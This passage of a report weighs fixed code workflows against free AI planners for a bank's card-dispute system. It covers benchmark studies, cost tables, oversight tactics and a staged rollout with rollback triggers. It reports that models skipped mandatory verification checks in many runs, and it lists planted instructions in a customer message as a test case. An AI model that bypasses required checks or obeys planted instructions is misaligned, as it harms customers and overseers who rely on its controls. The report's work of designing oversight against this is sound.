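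Lwin and Kumar emphasise that the fixed order was more robust in the worst runs, but its advantage was under one point for every model. The share of translations that were fully correct was 1.6 to 3.4 points higher under model control. Lwin and Kumar neither report how many times they ran each program nor test the differences for significance, so it is safest to treat the designs as about equally accurate.

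The difference in cost was much larger. For the more complex groups of programs, model control used 1.75 to 2.25 million tokens per successful translation, while the fixed order used 400,000 to 700,000. The token ratio is a better guide than the dollar figures, which are doubtful. Lwin and Kumar report more than $140 per translation for one group under model control, but 2.25 million tokens would cost at most $34 at the $15 per million output tokens that Dennis and colleagues list for Claude Sonnet.

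Programming tests give a clear signal after each attempt, which helps both designs. A bank has no such test for whether a customer's story is credible, so the two designs may not be as accurate on disputes, or perform equally well.

The test of LLM-as-Code, the design built from ordinary functions that call a model, lacked these controls. Qi and colleagues ran it on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks that an agent completes by operating desktop software. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, their agent completed 86.8 per cent of the tasks within 15 steps. The same model on its own completed 72.1 per cent with up to 100 steps. That figure, like all the others used for comparison, came from the benchmark's public leaderboard.

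Neither the paper nor its appendix defines a step. If one step of the program can include several model calls and mouse clicks, 15 steps may involve as much work as 100 steps of the plain agent. The two overall scores also seem to cover different tasks. Qi and colleagues' 86.8 per cent is an average over the three domains they targeted: the Chrome browser, the operating system, and tasks across several applications. Under any weighting of the domains that gives this average, the plain model would average 69 to 71 per cent on them. Comparing the overall scores therefore slightly understates the program's lead.

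A bigger problem is that everything around the model differed. The researchers built an agent for these domains, with its own prompts and its own way of operating the screen, and compared it with general entries on a leaderboard. The result shows that a purpose-built program can make the same model perform much better, but not how much of the gain came from putting the loop in code.

### Workflows that the model writes in advance

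In a third design, a model writes the whole workflow and a program then runs it, as in the dynamic workflows of Claude Code. *AgentOrch* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared this design with a plain agent loop on 650 business procedures involving services such as Slack, Jira and Salesforce. Each procedure had about five variants with different inputs and errors, 3,220 in all. In the workflow condition, the model wrote a complete workflow before it saw any variant, and the program ran that workflow on all of them without further model calls. In the agent loop, the model chose each tool call after seeing the result of the previous one.

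The main score combines two measures: whether the run made the right calls in the right order, and whether it had the right effects and no others. The agent loop scored higher with every model. Its lead was 40.7 points with the old GPT-3.5 Turbo, 15.1 with GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5 with Claude Opus 5. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.9 per cent with its own workflows and 68.4 per cent in the loop. Both recent models had reasoning mode switched on. The gap narrowed unevenly, and in three of five model families it widened from one generation to the next.

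Most of the problems were in the details of the calls. A model that writes a workflow in advance has to specify exactly how the output of one step becomes the input of another, without having seen either. When Liu and colleagues let models revise their workflows after seeing them run, scores rose by about 6 points on average. For the three models they analysed in detail, 93 per cent of the gain came from repairing workflows that had been invalid from the start. A validator that checked workflows before they ran produced three quarters of the gain without any trial runs. Any bank that lets a model write workflows should therefore validate them before running them.

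The agent loop made 23 times as many model calls per procedure as the workflow, averaged over three models. That ratio depends on how often the workflow runs. Each procedure had five variants, so the loop made fewer than five calls per case, while the workflow was written once for all five. If a bank used one workflow for 10,000 disputes, the model calls needed to write it would be negligible per dispute.

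This study provides little evidence about workflows that people write. Each procedure came from an existing automation, and the researchers used that automation's behaviour as the correct answer. Every task therefore has a human-written workflow that would get full marks by definition, well above the loop's 68.4 per cent. The score also requires calls to follow the reference order, so a run that used another permissible order would lose points. Several of the researchers work at Workato, which sells software for automating business processes.

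### Why the results differ

The results conflict less than they seem to, because "workflow" meant something different in each study.

| Task | What the workflow fixed | What the study measured | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel plans | Code ordered the steps and checked the rules | Plans that satisfied every rule | Workflow ahead |
| Service conversations | Code supplied one node's instructions at a time; a model chose the branch | Quality according to a model | Single prompt ahead |
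| COBOL translation | Code ordered editing, testing and retries | Tests passed, tokens used | Accuracy about equal, workflow cheaper |
| Business procedures | A model wrote every step in advance | Match with the reference calls and effects | Agent loop ahead |
| Desktop tasks | Code ran the loop | Tasks completed | Workflow ahead, with weak controls |

The code in the travel study prevented the model from choosing a restaurant twice, whereas the graph in the conversation study prevented almost nothing. A model chose the route in both conditions of the conversation study, and the main difference was how much of the procedure it could see when choosing. The conversation study is therefore evidence against splitting a conversation into small prompts, but it provides little evidence for or against enforcing rules in code.

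The measures also differ. If a dispute conversation were smooth, consistent and complete but ended with a refund that nobody approved, Qiu and colleagues would count it as a failure and Dennis and colleagues would not. The reverse would be true of a conversation that followed all four rules but annoyed the customer by asking for the payment date three times.

A bank can act on both findings by keeping the checks in code and giving the model the full procedure and conversation each time it replies. The guard tests in the last section come closest to testing this combination, because the agents in them also had the policy in their prompts.

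All of this evidence goes out of date quickly. The travel results come from a model released in May 2025, and the results on business procedures show how much the gap between the two designs can change from one model to another. A bank that has to choose now needs to test both designs on its own cases.

### Setting up a comparison

The bank could compare three versions of its dispute system: the fixed workflow, a free planner with the rules in its prompt, and the same planner behind a guard. The third version is worth the extra work because it separates the effect of enforcing the rules from the effect of fixing the path. All three should use the same model version, tools, rule text and time limits. Their builders should have equal time to improve them, using cases that don't appear in the final test. The bank should alternate between the versions during testing in case the supplier changes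 the model.

Staff should write down the facts of each test case in advance, including those the customer reveals only when asked. For the smashed parcel, the case file would record when the parcel arrived, its condition, who took it in and the correct outcome. A model can still play the customer, but it should answer "I don't know" to any question the file doesn't cover, so that it can't invent a different cause for each design.

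One set of cases should reflect the normal mix of disputes and show how each version would do on an ordinary day. A second set should contain rare and awkward ones:

- a merchant that trades under another name
- two subscriptions on different cards
- a request to split €640 into two refunds
- a payment service that times out after paying
- a message with planted instructions
- an approver who doesn't respond

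The bank should report the two sets separately, because an average over both would describe no real workload.

Five measures cover most of what the bank needs to know:

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Success | The share of runs with the outcome in the case file, and the share of cases with that outcome in all five of five runs |
| Violations | Broken rules per run, listed by rule, with the number of runs in which each rule applied |
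| Blocked attempts | Calls that a guard or precondition refused |
| Escalations | Cases handed to staff, divided into those that needed a person and those that didn't |
| Cost | Model calls, tokens, waiting time and minutes of staff time per finished case |

Repeated runs matter because two systems with the same average success rate can need different remedies. Suppose both succeed in 90 per cent of runs, but one always fails on the same tenth of the cases, while the other has a 10 per cent chance of failing each time it runs any case. If each case is run five times, the first system gets 90 per cent of cases right every time, and the second only 59 per cent (0.9 to the power of 5). The bank could send the first system's difficult cases to staff if it can recognise them in advance, but it can't predict which cases the second will fail on.

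Code can count most violations from the trace, using the automaton from the last section. It should accept any order the rules permit rather than compare the run with one reference path. People have to judge the rest, such as whether a refusal letter gives the true reason, and they shouldn't know which version wrote it. Listing violations by rule keeps many trivial ones from hiding a single unapproved refund. The number of blocked attempts shows how much the system depends on its guard, and a sudden rise after a model update would be an early warning.

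Escalations need to be reported separately because a system that hands every case to staff would never break a refund rule. They can also make up most of the cost. If a handover takes ten minutes of staff time at €36 an hour, it costs €6, more than the model calls for 20 of the insurance conversations in Dennis and colleagues' study. A design that costs a few cents more per case but avoids one handover in every 50 cases would save the bank money.

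The bank should compare success by running the same cases through both versions and looking at those where the results differ. Suppose that, of 400 disputes, the workflow alone gets 30 right and the planner alone gets 12 right. The other 358 don't show which is better. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 12 would happen less than 1 per cent of the time. If the bank used separate cases for each version, it would need about 430 per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 90 and 95 per cent success.

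### How many runs are enough

Rare violations need far more runs than differences in success. The calculation is the one used earlier for repeatability. After n independent runs without a violation, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is the rate p that satisfies:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05,   so   p ≈ 3 / n
```

So 300 runs again give a limit of about 1 per cent, and a limit of 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000. A bank with 100,000 disputes a year could then still have up to 100 violations. A single violation during the test raises the limit by more than half:

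| Runs | Upper limit with no violation | Upper limit with one violation |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.016% |

The bank should count only the runs in which a rule could have been broken. If one dispute in ten is above €500, 3,000 ordinary disputes test the approval rule just 300 times, and the limit for that rule is 1 per cent. A separate set of only disputes above €500 would test the rule as well with fewer runs.

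Repeating one case also adds less information than running a new one, because a model may handle some cases correctly every time and others never. As a rough guide, statisticians divide the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per case and ρ measures how alike runs of the same case are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If the bank runs 30 cases ten times each and ρ is 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so the 300 runs count as about 55 and the upper limit rises from 1 per cent to more than 5. The bank can therefore estimate the rate of violations much better by running 300 different cases once each than by running 30 cases ten times each, but it still needs some repeats to measure consistency.

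To show that a system breaks a rule less than once in 100,000 cases, the bank would need about 300,000 runs without a violation, and it would have to repeat them after every change of model. If code can enforce the rule, it makes more sense to put the check in code and test that code directly. The bank can then use large samples for questions that code can't settle, such as whether the model understood what the customer wrote.

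## Deciding where control should sit

Once the bank has tested both designs on its own cases, it knows roughly how often each one fails. It then has to decide which steps code should control and which to leave to a planner. General arguments help only up to a point, because there is a good counterargument to each.

### Arguments for control in code

A prompt cannot guarantee that a model will follow a rule, so Qi and colleagues treat compliance as probabilistic. They describe agent instructions with more than twenty rules, covering things such as file names and the order of writes, and argue that each added rule eventually competes with the others for the model's attention. Code written to check eligibility before issuing a refund will do so no matter how many other rules there are.

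This guarantee covers the sequence of steps but not the agent's judgement within each step, and the sequence can be wrong. Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, had a server give agents one step of a procedure at a time. One customer-service procedure put the test for escalating a case before the test for resolving it, so the agents escalated cases they should have resolved. In pilot runs, they scored 14 points lower than agents with the full procedure in their prompt. Reordering the tests reduced the gap to 4 points. The server had made the agents follow a faulty procedure consistently, but the record of each step made the fault easy to find.

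Compounding errors are another argument for putting control in code. If each step is right 99 per cent of the time and nothing catches the errors, a 20-step run is right only 82 per cent of the time (0.99 to the power of 20). At 99.9 per cent per step, the figure is 98 per cent. Qi and colleagues conclude that a stronger model makes fewer errors per step but cannot stop them from accumulating.

But both workflows and planners can include checks that catch errors so they can be repaired. Suppose a check after each step catches nine in ten errors, and each failed step it catches succeeds on the second attempt. The error rate per step falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, which brings the success rate of the whole run back up to 98 per cent.

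Errors can also compound in a workflow if a model chooses its branches. If each of six choices is 97 per cent accurate, the whole route is correct only 83 per cent of the time. Dennis and colleagues tested an insurance procedure with six such decision points, and the LangGraph version failed in 17 per cent of conversations. They blame routing errors but don't report the accuracy of each choice, so the match with this calculation may be a coincidence. The risk of compounding is a reason to check model decisions in either design.

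Bulycheva and Schmedders (2026), in *How a structured workflow can rein in AI’s rogue agents*, add practical reasons for companies in finance and law to use a workflow. With a workflow, a firm can predict the number of model calls per case and limit the data each call receives. In their contract review example, code identifies the type of contract, model calls extract clauses into fixed fields, further checks compare these with the firm's policy, and a lawyer signs off. They give no measurements. Their point about cost is weaker than their point about data, because a planner can also have a budget cap. A planner that might need any of a customer's records must have access to all of them, even if it opens only two.

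### Arguments for the planner

No designer foresees every case, as the merchant with a second trading name and the replaced card showed. A workflow can still deal with an unforeseen case if it detects that the case fits no branch and passes it to staff. That can be difficult, as with the subscription dispute, which looked like an ordinary double charge. But nobody has tested how the planner handles unforeseen cases. They are therefore a stronger argument for letting the planner search records, where a mistake does little harm, than for letting it pay money.

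Another argument is that splitting the work fragments the context. Dennis and colleagues blame this for their LangGraph agent's repeated questions and wrong turns. Schabert and Peters measured a similar effect in a larger experiment of 15,475 runs on 13 business procedures and four models. In each run, the model got either the whole procedure in its prompt or one step at a time from the server. The main score counted a correct answer only if the run had called at least half of the expected tools. Giving the model one step at a time lowered this score by 21.6 points for classifying videos and by 14 points for one procedure on referral abuse. Both procedures branch in ways that require looking ahead. The same approach raised the score by 39.8 points for detecting faked traffic, where models given the whole procedure had often skipped it.

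Code can control the order without hiding the rest of the procedure, though, as in the combination that the last section recommended.

The third argument is that better models make the surrounding structure obsolete. Dennis and colleagues suggest that models "may have outgrown the scaffolding". Forrester's *The Flowchart Is Dead — Long Live The Flowchart* argues that models and the software that runs them now handle much of the planning, tool selection and error recovery that companies used to build themselves.

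More capable models make fewer errors, but they can still bypass mandatory checks. One of the procedures Schabert and Peters tested resembles the checks a bank makes on new business customers. When the prompt contained the full procedure, each model bypassed the prescribed checks in between 31 and 49 per cent of the runs it answered correctly. The figure for the strongest model, Kimi K2.5, was 48 per cent. When the models received one step at a time, the range fell to between 0 and 8 per cent.

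The paper's introduction says that none of the verification tools ran in those cases, but its general definition covers any run that called fewer than half of the expected tools. When the researchers required every expected tool, the share of complete runs fell under step-by-step delivery, from 89 to 83 per cent for Kimi K2.5 and from 87 to 84 per cent for GLM 5. These stricter figures are uncertain because the benchmark doesn't list the tools each task needs. Still, the server released the next step when the model reported the current one complete, and such a report is weaker evidence than the tool's own result. The bank's code should therefore check for the recorded eligibility result.

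None of the four models was among the strongest available when the paper appeared. Current models may skip fewer checks, but the bank would still need a record to know whether they do. Forrester, on the other side of the debate, reaches a similar conclusion. Because it expects agents to plan more of their own work, it wants companies to enforce their policies separately from whatever chooses the agent's steps.

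### What a mistake costs

Schabert and Peters also found two drawbacks to control. Accuracy judged by the final answer alone fell by 2.5 to 4.7 points for the three larger models, and step-by-step delivery cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much. Whether control is worth these drawbacks depends on how serious a mistake would be.

Suppose the bank's workflow hands 8 per cent of disputes to staff, at €30 each, and gets 1 per cent of the rest wrong. A planner handles every case itself and gets 5 per cent wrong. The figures are invented, and the comparison leaves out model costs and assumes staff make no mistakes.

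| | Workflow | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time per case | 8% × €30 = €2.40 | €0 |
| Errors at €1,000 each | 92% × 1% × €1,000 = €9.20 | 5% × €1,000 = €50.00 |
| Total per case | €11.60 | €50.00 |
| Total if an error costs €20 | €2.58 | €1.00 |

At €1,000 per error, the planner breaks even only if it gets at most 1.16 per cent of cases wrong. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, the bank would need about 260 test cases without an error. At €20 per error, the planner is cheaper even though it makes about five times as many errors. With the error rates in the table, the two designs cost the same when an error costs about €59.

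The bank could also keep the workflow and give the planner only the 8 per cent of cases that now go to staff. A person costs €30 per case, so at €1,000 per error the planner has to get fewer than 3 per cent wrong. That is a looser limit than 1.16 per cent, but these are the hardest cases, and the planner's average over all disputes probably understates its error rate on them. If the planner gathers the evidence and a person still decides, the person's work takes less time. Cutting the cost of that work from €30 to €18 per case would save an average of almost €1 per dispute across all disputes.

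The bank should compare average costs only between designs that already enforce its four rules, because it has no right to trade an unapproved €640 refund against savings in staff time. It should also calculate costs separately for each type of error, because a clumsy sentence and a wrongly refused refund have very different costs.

### Five questions for each step

Bulycheva and Schmedders advise designing the process as if AI did not exist, then adding model calls where understanding language helps. This is a good way to find the mandatory steps, but it can preserve steps that exist only because people once did the work. The bank can instead list what has to happen in a dispute and ask five questions about each item:

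1. Is the path known? If experienced staff can list the actions before they see the case, code should run them in that order. If they would say that it depends on what they find, an agent loop may suit the step.
2. Is the order mandatory? If a rule requires one event before another, code has to enforce it, even around a step that the model otherwise plans.
3. Can anyone check the result? The model can have more freedom if code can compare its output with an independent record. If only a person can judge the output, the bank has to pay for that person's time.
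4. Can the bank undo the action? The planner can use read-only tools freely and prepare drafts, but code or a person should control anything that is hard to reverse.
5. How common are exceptions? Rare ones can go to staff. If they are common and alike, a programmer can add a branch. If they are common and all different, the step needs a planner or a person.

For the card dispute, the answers look like this:

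| Step | Path known? | Mandatory order | Check on the result | Can the bank undo it? | Exceptions | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verify identity | Yes | Before disclosure | Identity service's result | Not after disclosure | Few | Code |
| Gather evidence | No | After identity check | Code can see which searches ran | Nothing to undo | Many, all different | Model, in a capped loop with read-only tools |
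| Judge the claim | Yes | Before eligibility result | Partly, against records | Yes, until payment or refusal | Some | Code calls the model; staff read every "not supported" verdict |
| Check eligibility conditions | Yes | Before refund | Code can test them | Yes, until payment or refusal | Few | Code |
| Approve a refund above €500 | Yes | Before refund | Review of a sample | Yes, until payment | Absent approvers | A person, at a stop that code imposes |
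| Pay the refund | Yes | After eligibility and any approval | Payment receipt | With difficulty | Time-outs | Code |
| Send a refusal | Yes | After the decision | Code compares the reason | No | Few | Model drafts, code checks and sends |
| Answer the customer's questions | No | Account data only after identity check | Mostly by reading | No | Many, all different | Model writes, behind a guard on sending |
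| Handle a case that fits no branch | No | All four rules apply | A person | Depends on the action | Every case | Planner gathers evidence, a person decides |

The resulting design is mostly a workflow and uses planning where the evidence or the conversation is unpredictable. Code and a person both check the €640 payment before any money moves, regardless of the model's findings.

Sometimes the answers for a single step conflict. The path of a conversation isn't known in advance, which favours giving the model control, but nobody can unsend a message. The bank should divide the step so that the model writes the message and a guard decides whether to send it. For instance, the guard could hold back any message that mentions a refund without a receipt. It won't catch every misleading sentence, so staff also need to read a sample of the messages.

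Other work at the same bank may suit autonomous planning instead. Suppose an employee asks for past disputes similar to the one on their screen. A planner can do this whole task because the search has no known path or mandatory order, and the employee can judge the results at once. There is nothing to undo, and a mistake wastes only a few minutes.

### Reach and supervision

The five questions settle who chooses each action. Safin and Balta offer a design space for two related choices in regulated work. Autonomy uses the five user roles from the first section, operator to observer. Agency is what the system can see and change:

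| Agency level | What the system can do | In the card dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Work on the text it receives | Summarise the customer's message |
| 2 | Use local tools with no access to other systems | Find missing fields in a form |
| 3 | Read outside sources | Search payments and the merchant register |
| 4 | Write things that are cheap to undo | Save a draft refusal |
| 5 | Write things that are costly to undo | Pay €640 |

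Safin and Balta argue that a system with more autonomy should have less agency, because people have fewer chances to correct its mistakes. They add that approval doesn't change how reversible an action is. A refund is just as hard to recover after a person has approved it. Neither the autonomy scale nor the agency scale records who picks the next step, so a fixed workflow that pays refunds unsupervised would be at the top of both.

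They propose six tactics for changing a design's position. The last column applies them to the bank:

| Tactic | When it fits | In the card dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | A step needs review whatever the output | A person approves refunds above €500 |
| Escalation | Reliability varies and the system can detect doubtful cases | An "unclear" verdict goes to staff |
| Delegation to another agent | A specialised agent can do a subtask without sign-off | A worker searches the merchant register |
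| Tool provisioning | The set of tools doesn't match the task | The bank removes the tool for goodwill payments |
| Tool fencing | A necessary tool can do more than the task requires | The payment search covers only this customer |
| Write staging | The system would write irreversibly to an official record | The refund waits as a pending payment until code confirms it |

One of their worked examples is a public-sector organisation that sorts incoming PDFs, e-mails and receipts. The system assigns each item to a department, summarises it and sends it there by e-mail. The designers reused the existing document system but blocked every write operation the task didn't need, and they added tools for extracting text and sending e-mail. One agent wrote the summary, and another combined it with the output of existing classifiers to write a justification for every item.

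The designers considered having an expert approve each item before it went out. As the classifiers improved, they left this checkpoint out of the live system, which now escalates only items with low classifier confidence to an expert.

The example shows how to replace one tactic with another, but it gives no error rates or confidence threshold, so readers cannot judge from it whether the change was safe. Safin and Balta class the e-mails as reversible, partly because an employee who receives the wrong item can correct the mistake. If the bank sent account data to the wrong customer, no correction could undo the disclosure.

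### What deployed teams do

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams with deployed agents between April and November 2025. Sixteen kept the overall path in code, using structured workflows instead of open-ended planning. In one of these workflows, an AI insurance agent always looks up coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks in that order, but has freedom within each subtask. Only one team allowed unconstrained exploration, in an isolated environment with strict automated tests before anything reached the live system.

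The researchers also ran a survey, in which 86 of 306 responses described systems in production or pilot use. The earlier figure, that 68 per cent of agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes (the body of the paper says fewer than ten), comes from a question that only 60 respondents answered. In 47 per cent of those answers, the agent took fewer than five steps. The number of steps measures supervision rather than who controls the path, because a free planner can stop after five steps and a workflow can run for fifty.

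Teams also described limits on what agents could access. Some agents could only read data. For example, one that investigated faults wrote a report and left the repair to an engineer. Others worked through an interface that hid the live system, and some had the same access rights as the employee using them.

These results describe the teams the researchers could reach. They found the first interviewees through their professional network, and survey respondents through agent-building events, an online course and social media. The interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas, and company policy affected who could take part. Even with random sampling, a figure of 68 per cent from 60 answers would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way. Pan and colleagues say that readers shouldn't treat the figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The interviews are better evidence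 of why teams limit their agents, mainly to keep them reliable, than of how many teams do so.

Data from 2026 suggest that some agents now run longer, at least in programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed sessions of Claude Code. Between October 2025 and January 2026, turn length at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, then fell somewhat. The median stayed at about 45 seconds. New users let the tool run without approving each action in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

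So these users approve less in advance and step in when something looks wrong. That works for a programmer who is watching and can discard a bad edit, but it's a poor model for refunds, because the money may leave the bank before anyone can interrupt.

Anthropic also studied almost a million tool calls made by its customers' agents. About 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. A Claude model made these judgements from limited context, and nearly half the calls came from software engineering, so the figures are weak evidence about banks.

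*Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) examined 6,003 workflows that call a language model, all built with the automation tool n8n. In 41.8 per cent, the model's output passed through further logic or a check before it could trigger an outside action. In 26.5 per cent, it could trigger one with no detectable logic or check in between. Only 2.8 per cent had a detectable point where a person stepped in before the action. A system can therefore follow a fixed path and still act on unchecked model output. Because the sample contains only workflows, it can't show whether teams are moving to planners.

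None of these studies repeats Pan and colleagues' questions, so we don't know whether their figures have changed. In Forrester's view, planners have advanced furthest in coding, research and computer use, while mostly fixed designs still dominate in finance operations and customer service. Forrester gives no numbers, but the pattern fits the third of the five questions, since tests can check code much faster than anyone can check a disputed claim.

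### Moving control after launch

The bank's answers will change as models improve and staff see more cases. It needs a way to increase or reduce the planner's freedom without putting every dispute at risk.

Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, describe how the company T-Tech did this in customer support:

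1. For about a week, the system recorded what employees saw and did, and the developers trained a small model to predict the next action.
2. The model proposed actions, and employees accepted or corrected them.
3. A second model, the critic, learned from those responses to score proposals. The system carried out those above a threshold, but a person reviewed the end of every session.
4. Sessions could then run to the end without a person, as long as the scores stayed high enough.

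In a week-long trial with about 15,500 customers in each group, the final design completed 45 per cent of sessions without an employee. Average working time per customer fell 39 per cent, from 227 to 139 seconds, with no significant difference in quality. In a separate trial, moving from the third stage to the fourth cut working time from 188 to 150 seconds, a fall of 20 per cent, though the paper reports 25 per cent.

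A bank could use the same stages but would need a higher threshold. The paper's example target is that employees would accept 90 per cent of the important actions the critic lets through, and one doubtful refund in ten is far too many for a bank. Acceptance is also a noisy measure, because 37 per cent of rejections were about preference or optional steps. Employees accepted 87 per cent of proposed clicks but only 51 per cent of proposed messages, which is a reason to let the agent click and send messages without approval at different times.

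The bank should start by running the planner in shadow, on live cases but without affecting them. The program executes the planner's read-only searches and records any other call without executing it. Staff then compare the planner's finding with the actual decision. The comparison ends if the planner tries to ask the customer a question that wasn't part of the workflow, because there is no answer to give it.

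After that, the bank can widen the limits one at a time:

| Stage | What the planner may do | Before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Search live records, with no effect on the case | 300 reviewed cases without a serious error |
| Proposal | Show its finding to staff after they have noted their own | Staff agree with it on each type of dispute |
| Small refunds | Supply the verdict for refunds up to €50 | 300 reviewed refunds without a wrong payment, and time for complaints to arrive |
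| Larger refunds | Supply the verdict up to €200, then up to €500 | The same test at each limit |

Code runs the other eligibility checks and makes the payment at every stage, and a person always approves refunds above €500. The 1 per cent limit from 300 clean cases may be enough for €50 refunds but not for larger ones. If the bank raised the amount and added a new dispute type in the same week, it couldn't tell which change had caused a rise in errors. The wait for complaints matters because some mistakes surface late. Pan and colleagues describe an insurance team that learned of errors only from financial losses or delays in patients' approvals.

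The bank should decide in advance what will make it pull back. The thresholds here are invented:

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| Any payment or disclosure that broke a rule | Return all cases to the workflow at once |
| Blocked calls per case double within a week | Stop widening limits and read the traces |
| Staff overturn more than 2 per cent of sampled verdicts on one dispute type | Return that type to the proposal stage |
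| Escalations fall sharply for no known reason | Review cases the planner kept, since it may be guessing |
| The supplier changes the model | Return to shadow until the new version passes the tests |

T-Tech's system is similar. When a warning limit is reached for one type of issue, the system stops automating that type, and the model goes back to proposing actions while the developers collect new data and retrain it. Types with too few examples stay at the proposal stage. The last row of the bank's table reflects a problem reported in Pan and colleagues' interviews, where new model versions broke working agents and some teams had to keep the old model running alongside the new one.

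The bank can return control from the planner to the workflow only if it has kept the workflow up to date and enough staff trained and practiced to take the extra cases. It should also rehearse the switch. Disputes in progress are harder to move, because the planner may have completed steps in an order the workflow wasn't designed to handle. Code can use each dispute's trace to place it in the right workflow state, or send it to staff if no state fits.

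Control can also move towards code because the planner has done well. If traces show that the evidence loop almost always begins with the same three searches, a programmer can write them into the workflow and start the loop only when those searches don't settle the case. The bank then pays for fewer model calls, and testers can check the common path directly.
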